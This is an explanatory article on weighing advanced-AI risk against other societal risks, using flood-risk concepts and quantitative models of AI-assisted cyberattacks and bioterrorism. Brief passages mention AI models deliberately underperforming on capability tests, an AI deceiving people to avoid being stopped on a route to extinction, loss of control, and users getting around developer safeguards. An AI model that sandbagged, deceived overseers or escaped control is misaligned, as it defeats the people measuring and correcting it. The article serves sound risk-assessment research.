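# Assessing the risks of advanced AI in proportion to other risks to society

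## What a proportionate assessment of AI risk is

An assessment of AI risk estimates how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a particular harm, and how bad that harm would be. It is proportionate if the concern it raises and the effort it recommends match the size of the risk relative to the other dangers a society has to prepare for. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers all make these assessments, and their conclusions differ widely.

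On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known public warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to make the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A preamble, more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

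David Moschella replied the next month in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, an essay for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy institute. He argued that AI is unlike a virus, which has to be contained or eradicated, because it is a tool people want to use, and unlike nuclear weapons because it is mostly not military. He thought climate change was a closer comparison, because fossil fuels are also useful and widespread, and their harms build up over time. He expected a similarly gradual response to be enough.

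The Center for AI Safety's statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while Moschella ranks it with something slower and more manageable. These rankings can be examined, but neither text gives probabilities; those have to come from surveys of experts. The two arguments also address somewhat different questions, so both could be right. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the comparisons by saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries have managed to cooperate on nuclear risk. His point was about preparing early and together, whereas Moschella's was about what sort of technology AI is.

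### A river, a flood plain and a town

Most of the terms for settling such a dispute come from older fields, and they are easiest to learn from the example of a town built on flat land that a river sometimes floods.

*Risk* is the possibility of a stated harm, described by how likely it is over a stated period and how bad it would be. Britain's *Flood and Water Management Act 2010* also describes risk in terms of probability and potential consequences. The period is easy to forget, but it can change how serious a risk seems. A flood with a one in 200 chance each year has about a 14% chance over thirty years, and a householder reassured by the first figure could be alarmed by the second.

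A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, whether or not it reaches anyone. In this example, it is the river in flood. *Exposure* is who or what the hazard can reach, here the houses on the plain and the people in them. *Vulnerability* is how badly they would be hurt if it did, so a house with a raised floor is less vulnerable than one with a basement. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), adds a fourth factor, *capacity*, a community's means of coping, such as sirens and pumps.

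*Expected loss* puts these together. It is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over the outcomes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the plain holds 1,000 houses worth £200,000 each, £200 million in all. An ordinary flood comes in one year out of ten and destroys 3% of that value, or £6 million. A great flood has a chance of one in 200 each year and destroys 40%, or £80 million. Then:

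Expected loss per year = (1/10 × £6 million) + (1/200 × £80 million) = £600,000 + £400,000 = £1 million.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) makes much the same calculation for real places. The method in FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies exposure by yearly frequency and by the share of value lost in past events, and FEMA's *Riverine Flooding* takes the frequency from 24 years of records. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so assessors have to estimate the frequency from reasoning, tests and judgement, and most of the difficulty lies in making that estimate.

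If both kinds of flood become twice as frequent but the town moves 750 of its houses uphill, the hazard doubles while the expected loss halves, to £500,000. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) warns contributors to the UN's climate assessments not to write that climate change increases flood risk if they have looked only at the floods.

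People who write about AI confuse capability with consequence when they treat a test score as a level of danger. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when somebody tests or uses it, and a dangerous capability is a hazard. *Consequence* is the harm that follows in the world, which also depends on people, access, defences and chance. Similarly, an upstream gauge can measure a river's height accurately without showing how many homes will flood.

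In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) found that people writing about AI used "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. In her example, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups. It becomes a risk once the assessor adds a severity, such as "critical" (possible injury to several people), and a likelihood, which she set between one in 1,000 and one in ten. She pointed out that this is harder for AI than for most machines because a general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can assess its risk without first specifying where and under what conditions it will operate.

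The concepts of exposure and vulnerability, used in assessing flood risk, also apply to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines exposure as the extent to which an organisation's or group's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. The experts judged ordinary users of AI extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and firms that supply computing and data only minimally vulnerable to most risks. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the terms to software that courts use to predict reoffending, where a defendant's ethnicity, poverty or lack of schooling can make an error more damaging. The comparison with flooding is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal with an AI model looks for gaps in the defences.

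*Added risk* is the risk with AI minus the risk that would exist without it. Suppose a farmer upstream digs a drainage channel that doubles the chance of the great flood, to one in 100. The town's expected loss rises from £1 million to £1.4 million a year, so the channel's added risk is £400,000 a year. Attributing the whole £1.4 million to the channel would overstate its added risk more than threefold.

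The choice of baseline can also make the risk look too small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines a model's "marginal risk" as the risk it adds beyond existing models and other technologies. That is a sensible way to assess a single release. But if each release is compared only with what already exists, many releases can each seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing. Assessing the risk from AI as a whole requires a comparison with a world without AI.

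### Three groups of AI risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about.

- **Malicious use:** somebody sets out to do harm with the system. Criminals, for example, use AI-generated content in scams.
- **Malfunctions:** the system fails to do what its developer or user intended. It may write flawed code that someone then relies on. This group also includes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.
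- **Systemic risks:** the harm comes from widespread use, and can arise even if every system works as intended. Early signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations such as writing are an example. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

The groups sort risks by how harm could come about, regardless of its size. Malicious use, for example, includes both a faked voice on the telephone and a biological weapon. Extinction, the subject of the 2023 statement, has no group of its own, but people have proposed ways it could happen through weapons and through loss of control. Leaving a risk out also doesn't mean that it ranks low. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability, so they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

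The evidence is also uneven across the groups. There are documented cases of people harmed by AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

### In proportion to what?

People use "proportionate" to refer to at least three standards. A response can be in proportion to the expected loss, to the worst plausible case, or to what action can change. Suppose a town lies below a dam, and its council has £50,000 a year to spend.

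| Danger | Chance in a year | Damage | Expected loss a year | Expected loss that £50,000 a year would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flood | 1 in 10 | £6 million | £600,000 | £100,000 |
| Great flood | 1 in 200 | £80 million | £400,000 | £300,000 |
| Burst dam | 1 in 2,000 | £200 million | £100,000 | £20,000 |

The three risks can be ranked in three ways, none of them mistaken. The ordinary flood comes first by expected loss, the dam by worst case, and the great flood by what the money can achieve. The great flood is well ahead on that last measure, perhaps because a modest embankment would stop most of it.

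Disaster planners treat the first two approaches as different kinds of model. *Understanding disaster risk*, from the UN-run information site PreventionWeb, distinguishes deterministic risk, the impact of a single scenario, from probabilistic risk, which covers every scenario and its likelihood. The worst-case approach also depends on what counts as plausible. If a council ignores anything with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it will drop the dam from its ranking and the great flood will come first.

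Bengio and colleagues come closest to expected loss when they write about institutions acting in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) borrow a checklist from corporate risk management. It includes likelihood and magnitude, but also the "scope for further improvement in control", which is the third meaning. They add that a company can recognise a risk and still choose to tolerate it.

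For extinction, the choice between measuring expected loss and ranking by worst case matters a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year gives an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year, while a one-in-10,000 chance gives 800,000. The first figure is small compared with many familiar causes of death, but the second is not. Past events cannot be used to determine which probability is closer to the truth. This uncertainty has little effect on a worst-case ranking, where extinction stays at the top as long as the assessor considers it plausible.

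A good deal of the argument about extinction is really about the third meaning. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that the danger could become real, but recommends spending limited resources on more urgent harms first. Hendrycks held that it was not too early to build institutions. Those are rival claims about what effort now would buy, and two people could agree on every probability and still disagree here. (The Brookings argument leans on a premise that AI progress was slowing, which events have since overtaken. The point about scarce resources does not depend on it.)

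An assessment should therefore state which measure it uses to rank risks. Expected loss is the natural starting point because it accounts for all the outcomes, but the probabilities of extreme AI risks are so uncertain that a single figure hides too much. If the assessment gives a range for expected loss, along with the worst plausible case and the likely effect of action, readers can see which of these determines a risk's rank.

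"Proportionate" also has a legal meaning. Under EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, necessary (no lighter measure would work as well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to the safety tests that regulators can require of AI developers. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones when the results are unclear or worrying. The standard limits how burdensome a measure can be, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk, which has to come from elsewhere.

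### Alarmism and dismissal as errors

Overstating a risk means giving it a higher likelihood or severity than the evidence supports, and understating it means giving a lower one. People commonly call these "alarmism" and "dismissal". Moschella used the first term to label people, and the dispute over who was exaggerating returned in the autumn of 2026. The words are nearly useless as labels for camps because they direct attention to the speaker, when any error is in the reasoning.

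An assessment can become disproportionate at any step. An assessor overstates a risk by treating a model's test score as a measure of actual harm, by attributing all of the risk to AI when some of it already existed, or by assuming that nobody will respond. An assessor of flood risk, for example, would understate it by taking a decade without floods as proof that a river is safe, or by overlooking growth in the town beside it. One assessment can make both kinds of error, for instance by exaggerating how much an AI model helps a single attacker while undercounting the attackers. The two errors may cancel out and leave a reasonable total despite the faulty reasoning.

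Moschella's essay shows why it is useful to examine each step of an argument. He fairly complains that the 2023 statement came with no evidence. It is one sentence long, and a reader who concluded from it that extinction is as likely as another pandemic would be overstating the risk with no support from the text. His argument that thin evidence justifies a patient response is weaker. AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to gather, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", so a lack of proof in any given year is a poor guide to later years. He also considered twelve fears one at a time and judged each largely manageable, a method that cannot detect harm from several of them together.

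Sætra and Danaher describe two traps, failing to see a real risk and imagining one that does not exist. The first could end in catastrophe, while the second could lead a society to spend more on protection than the risk warrants and to lose benefits that AI would have brought.

An assessor avoids them by working in a fixed order. The assessor first states the harm, whom it would affect and over what period, then traces how a capability could lead to it. Next, the assessor looks for evidence on each link in tests and incidents, then collects expert estimates and checks what they measured. Finally, the assessor ranks the result against other dangers on the same scale, decides how much preparation it justifies, and reports the answer with its uncertainty.

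## Tracing the steps from a capability to a harm

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles that researchers use to test AI models. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve a little over half of them. That score is little help in predicting how much more cybercrime to expect, because it doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, what they could already do without it, or whether their victims' defences would hold.

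AI companies' safety policies still rely heavily on such scores. A company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and promises extra safeguards if a model crosses it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that these thresholds measure only the source of the risk. A company that never estimated the risk cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it. Testing capabilities one at a time can also miss a danger that arises only when a model has two of them.

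Their alternative is to write out everything that would have to happen between the capability and the harm, and to estimate each part separately.

### The links in the chain

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues break the risk into four quantities: how many people or groups would try, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. Multiplying them gives the expected loss from one scenario, and adding up the scenarios gives the total:

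Expected loss per year = Σ (actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success)

The Σ means "sum over all the scenarios". The chance of success is itself a product, because most attacks have several stages and the attacker has to get through all of them:

Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that the attacker passes one stage, given that they have passed the stages before it. Defences such as a locked door or a spam filter lower the p of the stage they guard. Sometimes an attacker can try two ways through a stage. If tricking an employee works 20% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 30% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%.

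AI can change any of these numbers, so an assessor calculates the risk twice, with and without AI, and takes the difference as the added risk. Loss of control need not involve an attacker, so for that risk the chain starts with how often some triggering event occurs. There is also no baseline without AI to subtract.

### A doubled score and a stubborn stage

Suppose (the figures are invented) that five gangs each try to break into 20 companies a year, or 100 attempts in all. A gang first needs a tool that gets it onto one of the company's computers, and these tools work 90% of the time. The gang then has to reach the main systems, which are on a separate network, and it manages this in only 5% of the cases where the tool worked. Each time a gang reaches the main systems, the company loses £1 million.

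| AI model the gangs use | Score on a hacking test | Tool works | Gang reaches main systems | Successes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | £4.5 million |
| Newer | 80% | 95% | 5% | 4.75 | £4.75 million |
| Latest | 85% | 95% | 40% | 38 | £38 million |

The newer model scores twice as high as the older one, but the expected loss rises by less than 6%. This is because it is better at writing break-in tools, which the gangs could already write, and no better at crossing from one network to another. The latest model scores only five points higher, but it can find routes between networks, and the expected loss rises eightfold. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have expected the newer model to add more risk than the latest one.

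When the probabilities of passing each stage multiply, improving attackers' chances at one stage raises the expected loss, even if they usually fail at another. If the tools had worked 45% of the time with the older model and 90% with the newer one, the expected loss would have doubled, even though the gangs still failed at the next stage 19 times out of 20. The newer model actually made little difference because the stage it helped with had almost no room left to improve. So the assessor has to find out how often attackers already pass each stage, and whether the capability would change that.

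### Six steps and nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues turn the chain into a procedure with six steps.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone, so the assessor keeps a small set that stands for the rest.
2. **Break each scenario down** into the four quantities, and the chance of success into stages.
3. **Estimate the baseline** from past frequencies, case studies and expert review.
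4. **Pick an indicator for each quantity**, usually a test whose tasks resemble what the attacker has to do.
5. **Estimate what AI changes.** Experts take a task from the test and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably do. They then estimate the new value of the quantity, with a lowest and a highest plausible figure, discuss their answers and revise them.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of expected losses instead of a single figure.

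The procedure depends on experts noticing bad numbers, and the team tested this on a small scale. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is mildly reassuring, but it comes from only one reviewer.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's fraudulent emails to espionage by a leading state. Its most detailed example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario, teams of about ten people rent the software from its makers, break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their public websites or devices, and steal data as well as locking it.

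Nobody keeps a register of such teams, so the researchers estimated how many there are. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware and that 200 of them are teams of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those teams target companies of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine teams, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range from one to 40. They also made three rough estimates of the number of attempts per year, getting 150 from a team's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a team would need. They settled on 200.

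Without help from AI, the team gets in 60% of the time. If each earlier stage succeeds, it then runs its software 50% of the time, gains an administrator's powers 70% of the time, spreads through the network 65% of the time and does the final damage 80% of the time. Each stage works at least half the time, but multiplying the five gives only about an 11% chance of success, close to the rough 10% that Murray and colleagues use for the whole attack. At 10%, ten teams each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 200 times. Roughly 30% of victims pay, so the teams would collect about 60 ransoms a year.

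These figures also imply a limit on how much AI could increase harm by making attempts more likely to succeed. A model that made the second stage certain would only double the number of successes, and one that made all five stages certain would multiply it by about nine. The numbers of teams and attempts have no such limit, and the human experts disagreed far more about those. If AI replaces scarce technical skill, many more groups could start making attempts. But a team also needs money, criminal contacts and a willingness to risk prison, none of which a language model supplies. A hacking test therefore cannot show how many groups would join, because that depends more on the criminals than on the technology.

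For seven of the nine scenarios, the models put the risk higher with the AI of autumn 2025 than without it. With an AI that could solve every task on the two tests used, the estimates were higher again. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the second comparison may now be the more relevant one. The direction of these results is more believable than their size, for several reasons:

- The team deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so "seven out of nine" is not an estimate of the share of cybercrime that AI makes worse.
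- Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts. Where both groups estimated the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.
- Fraudulent email showed the largest increase of all, but neither test measures the ability to deceive people. Both consist of technical hacking tasks.
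- The risk apparently fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. The researchers traced part of the fall to the way the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the averages down.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they have produced a list of specific claims that other people can dispute one at a time. A critic who thinks there are 100 such teams rather than ten can change that number and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a verdict such as "high risk".

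### The condition of the society

Harm per success, the last step in the chain, depends on how well the victims can recover. An attack on a hospital's records can kill patients in a country where hospitals don't keep tested backups, but the same attack would disrupt only an afternoon's work where they do. In the invented example, the latest model caused 38 successful attacks a year at £1 million each. If the companies could restore their systems within a day and the cost per attack fell to £200,000, the expected annual loss would fall from £38 million to £7.6 million, even with the same model and the same gangs.

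In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this for a whole country, borrowed from research on natural disasters. They sort the evidence under three headings. *Vulnerability* includes heavy reliance on digital services and poor public health. *Coping capacity* includes resources for the immediate aftermath, such as security specialists and stocks of medicine. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or checking who orders synthetic DNA.

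Vulnerability and coping capacity mostly affect the last step, the harm that follows a successful attempt. Adaptive capacity can also make attempts less likely to succeed or discourage people from trying.

When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they found several gaps, including weak stockpiles for health emergencies and too few government bodies meeting basic cybersecurity requirements. They could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because there is no agreed standard and much of the available data only ranks countries against one another. A country can rank near the top and still be badly prepared if the others are worse. For now, the framework is more useful for finding weak points than for producing a number to put in the formula. It also leaves out loss of control. Researchers have not yet defined that risk well enough to say what resilience to it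 would involve.

The paper suggests that developers could use the results to set safeguards, and that a model with some hacking ability might be less concerning in a country with strong cyber defences. Judging the risk by country works for a service that a company can restrict by country, but less well for a model anyone can download, because attackers will look for the least prepared victims, wherever they are.

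### Catastrophe and extinction

The chain of steps has to extend much further to end in a global catastrophe or extinction. A *global catastrophe* is an event or process in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. Extinction means that everyone dies, including people on remote islands, in submarines and in polar research stations. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors.

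In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by trying to describe one. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and the deliberate overheating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though they judged it immensely difficult to bring about. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone.

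This is a useful corrective to arguments that jump from "very capable" to "everyone dies". It shows how many separate things would have to go wrong, and it gives governments something to watch for. But it considers three methods separately, and a system able to carry out any of them could presumably combine them, using one to kill most people and others to reach the survivors. The study also argues that some of these threats would develop slowly enough for people to respond. That is less reassuring if the system is good at deception, which the study itself lists as a requirement. And a failure to describe a convincing route to extinction is limited evidence that none exists, because the system is assumed to plan better than the people looking for one.

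The study says much less about catastrophes short of extinction. Terrorists who used AI to start a pandemic would not need a system with its own goals, or one that could survive without human maintenance. The path to a catastrophe therefore skips some of the hardest steps on the path to extinction, but it adds others, such as the need for a group that wants mass death and can find a laboratory.

Invented numbers show what goes wrong when an assessor uses one chain for both. Suppose the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe this century is one in 100, and that one such catastrophe in 200 goes on to kill everyone. The chance of extinction by that route is one in 20,000. An assessor who treated every catastrophe as an extinction would overstate the risk of extinction 200 times over. One who showed that extinction was very unlikely, and stopped there, would miss a one-in-100 chance of at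 least 800 million deaths, an expected loss of 8 million lives or more. (Extinction could also come too slowly to meet the five-year definition of a catastrophe, through decades of rising heat for instance, so the second chain cannot always be an extension of the first.)

### Harms nobody has listed

The sum over scenarios includes only the scenarios somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, traces this weakness to the method's origins in nuclear and aerospace engineering, where it was developed for machines with known parts. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study used it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve or a pump fails, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for anyone to list most of the ways it could fail.

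Looking to the past, the usual remedy, doesn't help much. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst thing that can. They divide harmful events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. Their proposal aims to help people imagine events in the last group before they happen.

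Carpenter and colleagues want a regular exercise for AI, modelled on one the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government gives insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks how much they would expect to pay out. In the AI version, one group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. The organisers would publish the story with an updated estimate of the risk, and the cycle would start again.

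Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent of each other. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story are poor judges of its probability, and an underwriter who sees many stories can assign lower probabilities to the far-fetched ones. They therefore expect the process to temper overreaction as well as complacency. But every added detail makes a story less probable, since more things have to be true at once, even though it often makes the story more convincing. The car bomb on one corner in Atlanta is far less likely than a radioactive bomb somewhere in the United States. The risk will look too small if readers take the underwriters' estimate for the specific story as the probability of the general danger, and too large if the vivid detail sways the underwriters.

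Jackson and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe another approach that relies less on imagination. Assessors list an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace forwards from each item to possible harms, and back from each kind of harm to what would make it possible. This should turn up combinations that a team working from famous attacks would miss. It also takes a great deal of work, and assessors have to update the list whenever the systems change, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that maintain risk models over the years.

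Neither approach can show that a list is complete, but the assessor can allow for what is missing. Models of this kind often include a "leak term", an allowance for routes to harm that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple. This can make the estimated risk much too low. Suppose an attacker has one listed route that works one time in 100, and five unlisted routes that each work one time in 200. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 3.5%, not 1%. Any value for the leak term, including zero, is partly a guess, but zero is almost certainly too low.

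### Which way the gaps push the estimate

Besides unlisted routes, the cyber models omit some factors that would lower the estimate. They don't account for defenders, who can use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Murray and colleagues leave defenders out because attackers are likely to adopt new tools faster. That may justify the omission in a one-year estimate, but it is a weaker justification for estimates further into the future. The models also assume that the developer's safeguards do nothing to limit attackers' use of the AI. The team points out that determined users could still get around safeguards in 2025. If safeguards stopped half of the attackers and nothing else changed, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

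More of the omissions lower the estimate than raise it. The risk models count an attack as a failure unless it passes every stage, but a company whose files are locked suffers even if the thieves fail to steal its data. The risk models also include no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier crimes tend to attract more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate and that drew in twice as many gangs, the expected loss would quadruple. An AI model may also be more capable than its test scores suggest, because the testers did not bring out its full ability or because it deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues note that this error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, so adding more scenarios would not correct it.

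The most important omission for catastrophic risk is rare, enormous losses. The experts gave ranges for the average harm of an attack, but people find it hard to allow for extreme cases when estimating an average. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost £1 million each and the last one costs £10 billion. The average is about £11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say £1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

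These errors do not reliably cancel out, and which ones matter most depends on the scenario. For a common crime such as email fraud, the routes are familiar and spam filters keep improving, so leaving out the defenders could well be the larger error, making the estimate too high. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the unlisted routes and the extreme losses probably matter more, so the estimate is more likely to be too low.

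## Working through one case, from biology test scores to expected deaths

Biological attack is one of the few AI risks for which someone has estimated every step from a test score to expected deaths. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop it, and the questions are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

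As with the hacking tests, such a score is only the first step towards an estimate of the harm.

### Righetti's model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to supply the other steps. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, considers one narrow danger, in which a person acting alone, or a very small group, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger organisations and other kinds of weapon. Like the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, his model is a chain of quantities multiplied together:

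Expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share who could make the virus in a laboratory × share who would get past practical obstacles × share who would try in a year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

He estimates some of these separately for three groups of people.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
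|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a known virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

For all three groups, he puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths, a figure he bases on natural epidemics.

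"With AI" refers to a future system that crosses two thresholds. First, in a trial, it enables ten more graduates in every hundred to complete the laboratory work, which is why their figure rises from 1% to 11%. Second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The second threshold doesn't change any number in the model, because Righetti thought better planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the people AI had added to the pool.

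He estimates that without AI, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year. With AI, and before any new safeguards, 981,000 people could do it and the chance rises to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000, an increase he values at about $100 billion.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are in the groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to attack, while the biology PhDs, who account for most of the risk without AI, only double their success rate.

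In a further scenario, AI also helps to find new and more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because each epidemic is deadlier.

### Checking the arithmetic

An expected loss of 14,000 deaths a year doesn't mean that 14,000 people would die each year. In about 99 years out of 100, no such epidemic would happen. The figures imply how bad the other year would be. The chance of an epidemic rises by 0.85 percentage points and expected deaths rise by 12,000, so the implied toll is 12,000 ÷ 0.0085, or about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 gives about $8.3 million per life. (Righetti used $8.75 million, a figure from FEMA, and rounded the total.)

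The 1.4 million doesn't match the 2.5 million he lists as an input, and multiplying 1.0% by 2.5 million gives 25,000 expected deaths instead of 14,000. They differ because he combined the ranges for his inputs by repeated random draws, as Murray and colleagues did, and reported the median (the middle result). The 2.5 million is an average, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls it well above the middle of its range.

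Expected loss is an average over all the outcomes, so a median understates it when the results are as lopsided as these. If the results follow the lognormal curve that Righetti assumes for many of his inputs, the average is roughly four times the median, and the expected deaths with AI are above 50,000 a year. Comparing his median of 14,000 with an average for another danger, such as road accidents, would make the biological risk look too small.

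Righetti's 90% ranges are wide. His range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. For expected deaths, the range is 146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. For both measures, the top of the range without AI is higher than his central estimate with AI.

### Halving and doubling the inputs

Because the inputs multiply, the final estimate halves if you halve the share of people who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, or the number of deaths in an epidemic. Changing how much AI helps the graduates has a smaller effect, because it leaves the other two groups unchanged. The first three rows below follow directly from Righetti's results, and the last three are rough calculations from his central values.

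| Change to the inputs | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Half as many people would try | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Twice as many people would try | 4,000 | 28,000 | 24,000 |
| AI enables 5 more graduates in 100, not 10 | 2,000 | about 10,000 | about 8,000 |
| AI enables 20 more graduates in 100, not 10 | 2,000 | about 22,000 | about 20,000 |
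| AI makes nobody more willing to try | 2,000 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 |

In the last row, Righetti assumed that twice as many graduates and others would try if people knew AI made success more likely. That assumption accounts for about half of the added deaths, and no biology test can check it.

Willingness is also the input with the weakest evidence. Nobody has caused an epidemic in this way, so Righetti compared it with other rare acts of violence. He assumed that attempts might be about as frequent as publicly known attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, roughly one per ten million people each year, and then gave biology PhDs a higher rate and everyone else a lower one. Some people he surveyed gave far higher rates, up to 100 per million for the PhDs, but he treated those answers as an upper bound because he suspected that some people had misread the question. His own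 range for the PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, so halving or doubling the central figure covers only a small part of the uncertainty.

Righetti also varied the inputs himself. When he raised the graduates' laboratory success to 10% and kept every other input at its level without AI, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000.

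Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it. These estimates give some support to the general size of Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates, which probably pulled theirs towards his. Their individual answers also differed greatly, and some of their ranges didn't overlap.

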